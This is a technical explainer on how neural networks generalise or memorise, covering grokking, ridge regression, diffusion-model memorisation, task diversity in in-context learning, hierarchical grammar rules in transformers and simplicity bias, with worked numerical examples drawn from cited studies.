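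With a larger prime, half the table contains more examples, so memorising takes longer, while T_gen, counted in epochs, gets slightly shorter. Song and Ye extended their formulas to larger primes and found that the two curves no longer cross beyond about p = 168. Generalisation would then come first at every size, and no network would grok consistently. The uncertainty interval for this limit is 149 to 193.

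At p = 193, 197 and 199, none of the network sizes Song and Ye tried had a delay with all ten seeds. This fits the prediction, but some individual networks still generalised late. At p = 197, eight of the ten networks with about 3.3 million parameters were delayed by one or two epochs. They also found five cases of consistent grokking above the predicted limit, at p = 173, 181 and 191.

The exact limit is not very reliable. It comes from a different fit for memorisation time, 2.94 · exp(15.5f), based on networks with f above 0.22, but the curves separate at f = 0.07. At p = 113, a network with about 1.5 million parameters has f = 0.036, and this fit predicts memorisation in 5 epochs. Two such networks took 17 on average, close to the 18 predicted by the first formula. Using the first formula in the same calculation lowers the limit to about 117, but Song and Ye observed consistent grokking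 at primes up to 139.

In a separate study with five seeds, the measured times still crossed at all six primes from 173 to 197, where the formulas predict no crossing. The broader trend has better support, since the range of sizes that consistently grok does shrink as the prime grows. Cutting the training set at p = 197 from 50% to 40% of the table also brought back consistent delays. So more data can remove the delay by making memorisation too slow to finish first.

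### A linear model that provably groks

The race also occurs in *ridge regression*, which is linear regression with weight decay and is simple enough to analyse completely. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that ridge regression can go through all three stages of grokking. The model fits its training data, its test error stays high long afterwards, and eventually that error becomes small.

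The model multiplies each of m fixed features by a weight and adds the results. It has more features than training examples, so the weights can change in some directions without affecting its answers on the training data. Fitting the data can't correct errors in those directions, so the random starting weights stay almost unchanged there until weight decay removes them.

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 5, and the right answer is always 0. Its only training input is (1, 0), which involves only the first weight. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.001, each step multiplies the first weight by 0.8999 and the second by 0.9999. The new input (0, 1) involves only the second weight, so the model's error on it shrinks much more slowly than its training error.

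| Steps | Answer on the training input | Answer on the new input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 4.95 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.84 |
| 40,000 | 0 | 0.09 |

The model fits its training examples within 100 steps but needs about 40,000 to answer new inputs well. Halving the weight decay would double the number of steps needed to answer new inputs well but hardly affect the number needed to fit the training examples.

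For random features drawn from a bell curve, Xu and colleagues show that the test error stays above a threshold ε for at least

t₂ ≥ ln[(m − n)ν² / (8mε)] / (2.02ηλ)

steps, where n is the number of examples, ν² the variance of the starting weights, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. With 100 examples, 1,000 features, ν² = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01, this is about 12,000 steps. Using a standard estimate for large random matrices, their other bound puts the training error below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps.

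The delay between fitting the training examples and generalising grows without limit as weight decay gets weaker. Larger starting weights increase both the time to fit the examples and the time to generalise, but only logarithmically, and they increase the time to generalise more. Fewer examples lengthen the delay because the model fits them sooner, whereas in Power and colleagues' experiments less data lengthened it by postponing generalisation. Starting all the weights at zero would remove this kind of delay, because weight decay would have no starting weights to shrink.

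Xu and colleagues' proof doesn't contradict Notsawo and colleagues' result that weight decay generally finds the wrong weights when there are more unknowns than measurements. Xu and colleagues prove only that the prediction error becomes small, and they assume enough examples relative to the size of the true weights. The error threshold in their main experiments is also easy to meet. With 1,000 features and true weights of norm 1, the average squared answer is 0.001, so a model that always answered 0 would pass the threshold of 0.01. Grokking in these experiments therefore consists of losing the random starting weights, and the model hardly needs to learn the rule.

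The proof shows that a delay can occur without several layers or new features. Xu and colleagues found similar effects of the settings in two-layer ReLU networks, but those networks only had to learn to answer 0. Transformers can respond differently. When Song and Ye raised weight decay a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, T_gen fell about tenfold, the square root of the increase, whereas the linear model's bound would fall a hundredfold. They suspect that normalisation layers are responsible, because a simpler network came close to the linear prediction without normalisation and to the square-root pattern with it.

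### Diffusion models memorise last

Image generators can learn the general rule before they memorise, the reverse of the order in grokking. A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images, then makes new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. A model that fits its training data perfectly can only reproduce its training images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) investigated why this often doesn't happen.

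They trained models with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. The generated images reached their best quality after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of photographs. Copies of the training images began to appear only later, after about 300 steps per training image. (The team counted an image as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training image as from the second nearest.)

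With 1,000 photographs, copying would therefore start at around 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 at around 3 million. With fewer than about 330 photographs, copying would start before the images reached their best quality.

Larger training sets delay memorisation even when models see each image equally often. With 512 images in each update, a model trained for 300 steps per image sees every image about 150,000 times, whatever the size of the set, so the delay could have come from needing a fixed number of repetitions. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the whole training set in every update, so that models trained for the same number of steps had seen each image equally often. Memorisation time still grew in proportion to the number of images.

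Their explanation is that the function that reproduces the training images is very irregular, with sharp changes around each image. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and a smooth approximation is enough to generate new faces. The sharp details take longer to learn when there are more training images. The team also derived the same two training times, an earlier one for generating new faces and a later one for memorising, in a simplified model with fixed random features.

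Model size has a different effect here than in modular division. Doubling the network's width halved both the time to generalise and the time to memorise, so their order stayed the same. With enough training images, a model has too few parameters to reproduce them all and never memorises, however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues tested only models with 1 to 16 million parameters, and mostly used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. With the more common Adam optimiser, they again found separate times for generalising and memorising on artificial data, but both came after far fewer steps.

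### Stopping early or training longer

A rising test loss can be a reason either to stop training or to continue. If Power and colleagues had stopped their division run when its test loss rose, they would have been left with a network that had only memorised. In a diffusion model, a rising test loss means that the model has begun to fit the details of its training images. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the loss starts to rise before the model produces copies of those images, so stopping at that point can preserve image quality and avoid copying. Their models trained on few images went on to memorise and showed no sign of recovering later.

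More data shortens the delay before a grokking network generalises and gives a diffusion model more time before it memorises. If more data isn't available, stronger weight decay can shorten the grokking delay and takes less compute than extra training, but if it is too strong, the network no longer fits its data.

An engineer who doesn't know whether a network will learn the general rule before or after memorising can save copies at regular intervals and keep training. If the network learns the rule first and memorises later, an earlier copy will still generalise. If it groks, a later copy will generalise, though test performance before the jump gives little indication of how much later.

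## How does the variety of training data decide what a network learns?

The networks that learned modular arithmetic each trained on a single task, so more data meant more examples of that task. Language models train on many tasks, and users then give them new ones. *In-context learning* is working out a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. But a network can also use those examples only to recognise a task from its training, then answer from what it has stored about that task. Both methods work on familiar tasks, so the difference matters only when the task is new.

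### Recalling a task or working it out

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each input x is also a list of eight numbers, and the output y is w · x (the sum of the products of matching entries) plus random noise. A transformer receives up to 16 pairs of x and y from one task and predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it.

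The team trained each network on a fixed set of M tasks, with new inputs and noise in every sequence. The sequences never repeated, so the network couldn't do well by storing answers, but it could store the M tasks.

A network that stored them perfectly would match the *dMMSE* predictor, short for discrete minimum mean squared error. This predictor estimates w as a weighted average of the training tasks:

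ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M

The weight pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²), where Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the pairs so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. Tasks that fit the pairs badly get almost no weight. No other predictor has a lower average error on the training tasks.

The general method is ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay), which ignores the training tasks and estimates w from the pairs alone:

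ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X contains the inputs so far, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression has the lowest average error when new tasks are drawn from the full bell-curve distribution that produced the M training tasks.

Suppose each task is a single number, the training tasks are 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every x is 1 and the noise happens to be zero.

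| Hidden task | Examples | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 (in training) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 (new) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 (new) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

dMMSE needs only one example on the training task. On the new task, its estimate gets worse with more examples because they shift all the weight to the nearest training task.

### More tasks or more examples of the same tasks

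In their main runs, Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences and varied the number of tasks the sequences were drawn from. With up to about 64 tasks, the network matched dMMSE, so it did very well on training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions gradually approached those of ridge regression, until it solved new tasks equally well. Its training loss was then higher than it would have been with dMMSE.

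Raventós and colleagues then kept the set of tasks fixed and trained on two or four times as many sequences. The extra sequences made the network's predictions less like those of ridge regression when there were between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, but more like them when there were 32,768. They call the point between these results the *task-diversity threshold*. This threshold is a number of tasks, whereas the critical dataset size is a number of examples of one task. Below the threshold, training on more sequences from the same tasks makes a network worse at learning new tasks.

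When the researchers trained a smaller transformer four times as long, its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. This suggests that networks above the threshold didn't fail to store every task just because their training was too short. The transformer also did better than a version of dMMSE in which the researchers blurred the training tasks by whatever amount worked best on new ones, so the networks weren't using a blurred memory of the training tasks either.

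The training tasks don't have to cover the space of possible tasks densely. Each time the team doubled the length of w, from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold also roughly doubled, from about 16,000 tasks to 33,000 and then 66,000. The number of tasks needed to cover the space at a given density grows exponentially with the length of w, so the networks must have been doing more than matching each new task to a similar training task.

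Weight decay lowered the threshold but also made performance worse. Making the smaller network wider or deeper raised the threshold, which fits the idea that a network with more capacity can store more tasks before it switches to the general method.

### What counts as variety?

The number of tasks is only one kind of variety. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines variety by low-dimensional subspaces, which are flat slices through the space of possible tasks. With enough of this kind of variety, models could solve tasks from regions outside the training distribution. They also trained faster, because they first learned what the tasks had in common and then quickly learned the differences. The mix of sentence types has a similar effect in grammar learning.

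The benefit of variety also depends on how the network learns. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) raises the number of tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the total number of training prompts at 1.2 million. It compares a learner with fixed features, as in lazy training, with one that forms new features. More tasks narrow the accuracy gap between training tasks and new tasks for both learners. The learner with fixed features gains accuracy on new tasks but loses it on training tasks, while the gap for the other learner narrows mostly because it improves on new tasks.

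In classification, how often each class appears also matters. In this kind of experiment, a network sees a series of labeled items and then has to label one more. It can copy the label of a matching item in the series, or ignore the series and use a label it stored during training. According to Raventós and colleagues, Stephanie Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that a network needs two properties in its data to develop in-context learning in this setting. The data must have *burstiness*, meaning that items of the same class tend to appear close together, and it must include rare classes.

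Bursts and rare classes both make the context more useful than memory. A burst puts the answer in the context, and a network sees a rare class too seldom to store its label reliably. But the effect of rare classes can disappear with more training, as the network sees more examples of each class.

### A general solution that doesn't last

Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) that in-context learning can disappear. According to Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), networks trained on classification gradually stopped using the labels in the context and used stored labels instead, so they failed when the labels in the context were new.

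*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, found that the final strategy combines stored answers with information from the context. This strategy and in-context learning also help each other develop, which may explain why in-context learning appears at all, even though it is eventually replaced.

Carroll and colleagues studied the same change in linear regression. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps, without weight decay. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards ridge's, then rose until it was close to dMMSE's. It was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks, step 9,200 with 64 and step 14,700 with 128. Further training made the networks better on their training tasks but worse on new ones.

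With 362 tasks or more, the networks came to behave like ridge regression and stayed that way until training ended. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold at least 45 times higher, although both teams trained on a similar number of sequences. The networks had different shapes, and the teams defined the threshold differently, so neither figure is a general requirement.

In grokking, stored answers do not help with new sums. Here, a network that recalls the training tasks gets a lower loss than ridge regression even on new sequences from those tasks. A network that had lost the general method would therefore do better on ordinary held-out data from the training distribution than one that had kept it.

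Recall has a lower training loss than ridge, which explains why training would end with recall but not why a network learns ridge first.

### Fit against complexity

Carroll and colleagues propose that ridge is simpler and that simplicity matters most early in training. They take the idea from *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that studies models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same outputs.

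The theory is about Bayesian inference, which doesn't follow one network through training. It assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates those probabilities as data arrives. The settings close to one solution form a region, and the region's total probability depends on how well they fit the data and how many of them there are. For n examples, the negative logarithm of this total, apart from a constant shared by all regions, is approximately

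nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss of the solution, measured as a negative log-likelihood, and log is the natural logarithm. The *local learning coefficient* λ measures complexity. It is small when many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and we can think of it as a count of the parameters that matter. The region with the lowest total is the most probable.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 40.

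| Examples, n | Simple: 0.02n + 10 log n | Complex: 0.01n + 40 log n | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89 | 286 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 292 | 468 | Simple |
| 31,000 | 723 | 724 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 2,115 | 1,461 | Complex |

The complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower per example, so its total advantage grows in proportion to n. Its extra complexity adds a penalty of 30 log n, which grows much more slowly. The two are equal near n = 31,000. The switch from the simple solution to the complex one is abrupt because the totals are logarithms of probabilities. At 29,000 examples the simple solution is more than 50 million times as probable as the complex one, and at 33,000 the complex solution is more probable by a similar factor.

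By the same reasoning, the regression networks go straight to recall when there are few tasks, because recall is then both simpler and more accurate than ridge. As the number of tasks rises, recall gets more complex because there is more to store, and its advantage in loss shrinks because the training tasks come to resemble the full distribution. Training should then reach ridge first and stay there longer. If the difference in loss in the example were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the crossing would move to about 386,000 examples.

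To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated λ by making small changes to the weights of trained networks and measuring how much the loss rose. For networks that ended up using recall, λ increased with the number of tasks, and it passed ridge's λ at around the number of tasks where ridge began to appear temporarily. But the recall networks' λ levelled off above 32 tasks, although the explanation requires it to keep growing. They suspect the networks only partly learned dMMSE.

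### Predicting the switch

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar trade-off into numerical predictions. They treat a network's output as a mixture of a memorising predictor and a generalising one. After N training steps, the memorising predictor's share is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

The memorising predictor's loss on the training tasks is lower than the generalising predictor's by ΔL, and its complexity is higher by ΔK. At the start of training, N is small, so the complexity term outweighs the loss term. This makes η negative and gives the generalising predictor the larger share. The loss term grows with training and eventually exceeds the complexity term.

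Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that could make the predictions. Nobody can compute that exactly, so the team compressed the code and data for each predictor and used the file size. The memorising predictor's file has to include the list of training tasks, so it grows with the number of tasks. The formula has three adjustable values, α, β and γ. α slows the effect of new data, and γ sets its scale. The team raises the file sizes to the power β before subtracting them, so β sets how heavily complexity counts.

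Besides regression and classification, they tested the formula on a simpler problem in which a network is given a series of draws from an urn of coloured balls and predicts the next colour. The memorising predictor compares the draws with the urns from training. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each colour and uses the resulting proportions as probabilities. After three red balls, one blue and no green, it gives red a probability of 4/7.

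The team tried 72 combinations of problem and settings, each with 11 training runs, and fitted the three values to part of the data each time. The formula then predicted the networks' outputs closely, including for numbers of tasks and steps outside the fit. In regression it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. It also gives the time at which the two predictors have equal shares:

N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

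If α is 0.5, for example, the exponent is 2, so doubling the ratio in the brackets makes the general solution last four times as long. More tasks raise ΔK and lower ΔL, so N* grows faster than the number of tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that doubling the number of tasks delayed the turning point in their small networks by only about 40%, which seems to contradict this. But they recorded when a network was closest to ridge, while Wurgaft and colleagues recorded when it was halfway to recall, which comes later.

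Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted penalty on complexity fell as width increased. A larger model may therefore need more varied data before it learns the general method.

These results are impressive for a formula with three fitted values, but they depend on knowing both candidate solutions in advance. File size is also a rough measure of how complex a solution is for a transformer. In three of the classification settings, the team had to multiply the size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good fit. They evaluated the predictions only on sequences from training tasks, so the formula's accuracy on new tasks is unknown.

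### Does training follow the trade-off?

Bayesian inference considers all settings of the weights together, whereas training follows one path through them, so a network can fail to learn the solution that Bayesian inference favours if that solution forms too slowly. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) tested whether speed matters by directly changing how fast a solution forms.

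Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from *Markov chains*, in which the current state sets the probability of each possible next state. To predict the next state in a new chain, a network can look back at what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. To recall a known chain, it has to identify the chain from the sequence and use stored probabilities. They found a separate circuit for each method. The recall circuit summarises the whole sequence in a list of numbers. When they replaced this summary with one from a different chain, the network's predictions matched that chain, so this circuit looks up a stored chain.

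The networks learned to recall the chains when there were fewer than about 94, and learned the general method first when there were more. Near 94, the outcome depended on the random seed. Of 64 networks, some formed the general circuit early, while others hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps.

The team then slowed learning in part of the general circuit, without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. In a second experiment, they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain each sequence came from, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

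The first experiment is the better test, because telling the network the answer also makes recall simpler. Slowing one circuit changes neither the loss nor the complexity of the finished solutions, so a trade-off between only those two can't explain the shift. At this threshold, the outcome depends on a race between the circuits, much like the one between T_mem and T_gen in Song and Ye's networks. Gibson and colleagues explain that the circuit that gets ahead supplies more of the prediction, which weakens the training signal to the other.

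Above this threshold, the networks could still switch to recall later, but the general method lasted longer as the number of chains increased. The team infers from these longer delays that there is a second threshold above which networks never switch, because they can't encode so many chains. The second threshold is harder to establish because the loss was still falling slowly, and some of those networks might have switched with more training.

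Carroll and colleagues' theory implies that networks in the regression experiments should always end up recalling their training tasks, yet those trained on many tasks showed no sign of moving away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues list several possible reasons: the networks may have had too little capacity, trained for too short a time or lost flexibility late in training, or training may not follow the Bayesian trade-off. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which suggests that capacity has some effect.

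Wurgaft and colleagues claim to have refuted Raventós and colleagues' view that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge. But in their own runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks were still getting closer to ridge when training stopped, as Raventós and colleagues had described. The networks also approached the memorising predictor, and did so faster, which is a reason to expect them to switch to it eventually, but nobody has shown that they would.

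Two more studies reproduce parts of the pattern in models simple enough to solve mathematically. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) uses artificial documents that mix several topics. Above a certain number of topics, the in-context solution appears first and later gives way to one specialised to the training topics. The in-context solution lasts longer as topics are added. The model's predictions match trained transformers without fitting any parameters.

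All of these experiments use synthetic tasks, so researchers can count the tasks and calculate the best possible predictor. Ordinary text isn't divided into tasks. A thousand translated sentences could count as one task, or as many tasks if each subject or style counts separately. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to sort a text collection into tasks and measure its diversity, so developers can't yet use their threshold to decide how varied a language model's training data should be.

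## When several rules fit the training data, which one does a network learn?

A network that learns a narrow rule can pass an ordinary held-out test, as the stars-and-moons network did, so test accuracy doesn't show whether a network has learned the general rule. Researchers have often used English grammar to study which rule a network learns, because they can write down both rules and construct sentences on which the rules give different answers.

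### Two ways to form a question

English speakers turn "The newts do see my yak" into the question "Do the newts see my yak?" by moving the auxiliary verb "do" to the front. Two rules fit this example. The *linear rule* is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. The *hierarchical rule* is to move the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires working out how the words group into clauses.

Both rules work for "The newts do see my yak who does fly", because the main auxiliary comes first. They differ when another clause comes between the subject and its verb, as in "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", an example from McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*

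| Rule | Auxiliary it moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | don't | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? |
| Hierarchical | do | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |

Only the second result is correct English. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions like this and yet all learn the hierarchical rule, so they must have an innate bias towards rules based on structure.

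McCoy and colleagues tested whether neural networks have such a bias. They trained networks without any of the questions that separate the two rules, then tested them on those questions. The first word of a network's answer shows which auxiliary it moved. The networks also learned to copy statements unchanged. Some of these statements had a clause after the subject, so the training set included sentences like the one about the zebras, but never as questions.

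### The effect of architecture

The team first used networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update a list of numbers after each word. They compared three designs for the updating step: the simple recurrent network (SRN), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM). They tested each design without attention, with attention that selects words by position, and with attention that selects them by both position and content. The table gives the median share, over 100 random seeds, of separating questions that began with the main auxiliary.

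| Design | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

These choices changed which rule the networks learned, though none has an obvious connection to grammar. Their effects also depended on each other, with attention by position producing more hierarchical answers than attention by content in GRUs but fewer in SRNs.

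Part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs comes from the range of their internal values. A GRU keeps these values between −1 and 1, while some of an LSTM's can grow without limit, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count words and so track their order. When McCoy and colleagues added a limit to the LSTM with attention by position, its score rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the corresponding GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

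A second task showed that the GRU's 78% score on questions didn't reflect a general bias towards hierarchical rules. The networks had to put past-tense sentences into the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "My zebra by the yaks swims", but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun writes "swim". On sentences like this, where the subject and the nearest noun differ in number, every word-by-word network that passed the ordinary test got at most 5% right, and the same GRU got none.

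Only one design mostly followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks, scoring 99% on questions and 94% on tense. It combined words in the order given by each sentence's correct grammatical tree, both when reading and when writing. With incorrect trees, its scores fell to 5% and 7%. A GRU that received the correct structure only as brackets in the text scored 35% and 0%. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a network may need the right structure built in to generalise as people do, at least when it learns from text alone.

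### The hierarchical rule can arrive late

Transformers have no such trees built in, and two earlier studies had concluded that they learn the linear rule. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that those studies had stopped training too early, when accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences levelled off.

Murty and colleagues trained transformers for 300,000 steps on the same two tasks. With the best number of layers, average accuracy on separating questions rose from below 40%, when the earlier studies would have stopped training, to a little under 90%. On the tense task, it rose from below 50% to a little under 80%. They call this late improvement *structural grokking*. Unlike networks learning modular addition, these networks could already handle new sentences of the familiar kind before the improvement, so they moved from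 a narrow rule to a general one.

Depth also affected whether networks succeeded. The team tried between 2 and 10 layers, with ten seeds at each depth. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. The earlier studies had used one to three layers, or twelve, so their depths were unfavourable too.

The weight norm grew in all these networks, and the shallow ones that never learned the hierarchical rule had the largest norms for their depth. A better indicator was how closely a tree-shaped computation could reproduce the network's own, and the match was closest at the most successful depth. But even the networks that failed had an internal structure close to the correct grammatical trees, so a network can represent a sentence's structure to some extent without using it to form questions.

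Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) offer a possible reason for the order in which rules appear in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*. They trained transformers on artificial sequences generated from trees, and the networks learned relations between nearby symbols before more distant ones. A rule that relies on neighbouring words could appear early for the same reason, though their experiments did not compare two rules that both fit the training data.

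### Which sentences favour which rule?

The training data can also determine which rule a network learns, even when both rules answer every training question correctly. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the training questions the same and changed only the statements that the transformer had to copy. Some statements were *right-branching*, with any extra clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait." Others were *centre-embedded*, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move."

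All the networks got 100% on the ordinary test. When the training data had no centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 random seeds produced a network that learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

Qin and colleagues attribute this to the information a network needs to predict each kind of sentence word by word. In a right-branching sentence, the subject comes right before its verb, so the network can choose between "does" and "do" from the previous word alone. In the centre-embedded example, the word before "does" is "sing", so the network has to connect "does" with "unicorn", four words earlier. The clause in between can be any length and can have its own subject and verb, so keeping track of clauses is more efficient than storing word sequences.

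McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks also copied centre-embedded statements during training, but most still learned the linear rule, so these sentences don't affect every network in the same way. The training objective may be one reason. Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, which found that transformers learned the hierarchical rule only when they were trained on language modelling, which means predicting the text itself.

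The tense task gave a similar result. With 5% centre-embedded sentences in training, most training runs did worse than chance on right-branching sentences where the rules give different answers. As the share rose towards 50%, most runs came to handle both kinds of sentence.

### Why mixtures make training unstable

Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome hard to predict. In some runs, accuracy on the separating questions swung up and down throughout training, while training loss and ordinary test accuracy stayed steady. Qin and colleagues measured the swings as the average size of the change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. For example, a run that goes from 20% to 80%, 30% and 90% has an average change of 57 percentage points, and a run that stays at 0% has an average change of zero.

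The stable runs all ended near 0% or near 100%, whatever the mixture. When 10% of the copied statements were right-branching, some seeds led to the linear rule, some to the hierarchical one, and others to runs that kept changing. Both rules answer the training questions correctly, so those questions don't determine which rule a network learns. The two kinds of copied statement favour different rules.

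Qin and colleagues argue that structural grokking depends on this competition. In their account, a network trained on only one kind of statement learns the matching rule straight away, and a late change can happen only when the training data mix different kinds. If so, longer training is not a reliable remedy. It helped most of Murty and colleagues' networks at the right depth, but an unstable network can do well at one checkpoint and badly at the next.

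The variety of sentence structures has a separate effect. Qin and colleagues measured it by counting the different grammatical trees among the copied statements, ignoring the choice of words. When all of these statements were centre-embedded, networks trained on fewer than 5 trees trained stably but applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 trees, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule for all structures.

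But variety also helped networks learn the wrong rule consistently. When 99% of the statements were right-branching and the remaining 1% covered many different trees, the networks reliably learned the linear rule. More variety made them apply one rule everywhere, and the dominant kind of sentence determined which one. A developer who adds varied examples without checking that they favour the intended rule may therefore get a network that applies the narrow rule more consistently.

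### Simple features and simple functions

A common explanation for which rule a network learns is *simplicity bias*, a tendency to learn the simplest one that fits the training data. Whether this helps depends on what "simple" means and which rules are available.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures the simplicity of a *feature*, a part of the input that helps predict the answer, by how few straight cuts it takes to separate the classes. One cut is enough if one class always has positive values and the other negative, while classes that alternate in five bands along a line take four.

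The team trained networks on inputs with one single-cut feature and 49 four-cut features. Any one of the 50 was enough to predict the class perfectly, but the networks used only the single-cut feature. Shuffling its values between examples reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 had no effect. When the team removed the single-cut feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the others, which shows that they were able to learn the four-cut features.

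Shah and colleagues then made images by placing a handwritten digit above a picture of a vehicle. The digit 0 always came with a car and the digit 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the digit gave no information.

Relying on one feature makes a network fragile. If it combined all the features, someone would have to alter many of them to change its answer. A network that uses only the digit gives the wrong answer after a small change to a few of the digit's pixels, even if the picture of the truck is clear.

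Simplicity bias can lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another experiment, the simple feature was uninformative for 10% of examples, so a network relying on it alone could get at most 95% right. Each complex feature still predicted every example. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway, and their test accuracy was 94 to 95%. Their training accuracy was 98 to nearly 100%, which suggests that they memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a better rule.

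These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers build data with obvious features because there is no general definition of a feature. Results on such data show that the bias can be extreme, but not how often it is extreme in natural data. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that even without a shortcut, the bias can harm performance on some groups in balanced data merely because those groups are more complex for the model.

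In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) define the simplicity of a function, which here means a network's answers to every possible input. They write the answers as a string of zeros and ones, and count the function as simpler the more a compression method can shorten the string. A function that always answers 0 is very simple, while one with random answers is as complex as possible.

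Their networks learned functions of seven binary digits, which have 128 possible inputs. When a network trains on 64 of them, about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training data and differ only on the other 64. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than chance on the test.

To measure the networks' bias before training, the team set the weights at random many times and recorded which function the network computed each time. With ordinary starting weights, the probability of a particular function was roughly proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel and the network is about equally likely to start at any level of complexity.

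A somewhat weaker bias towards simple functions would make complex ones much more likely overall. If the probability of each function fell only as 2^(−K/2), the total for all functions of complexity K would grow as 2^(K/2), and a complexity of 100 would be 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely as a complexity of 20. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in real networks by using larger random starting weights with a particular activation function. These networks still favoured simple functions, but not by enough to outweigh the much larger number of complex ones. After training, they did much worse than ordinary networks when the correct function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was complex.

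### When does simplicity favour the general rule?

The function that ordinary networks found most often was typically simpler than the correct one, so the same bias that helps a network generalise can also lead it to a rule that leaves something out. More data usually corrects this. In the preprint of their study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard and colleagues estimate how likely a network is to end up with a function by multiplying its probability before training by

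(1 − ε)^m

where ε is the share of inputs that the function gets wrong and m is the number of training examples. This is the chance that a partly wrong function fits m randomly chosen examples. If a function is wrong on 10% of inputs, it has a 35% chance of fitting 10 examples but only about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64.

The formula also indicates why narrow rules persist. If the training examples come only from inputs on which the narrow rule is right, its error on them is zero, and (1 − 0)^m equals 1 for every m. More examples of the same kind therefore cannot rule it out, and the network's bias and chance determine which rule it learns.

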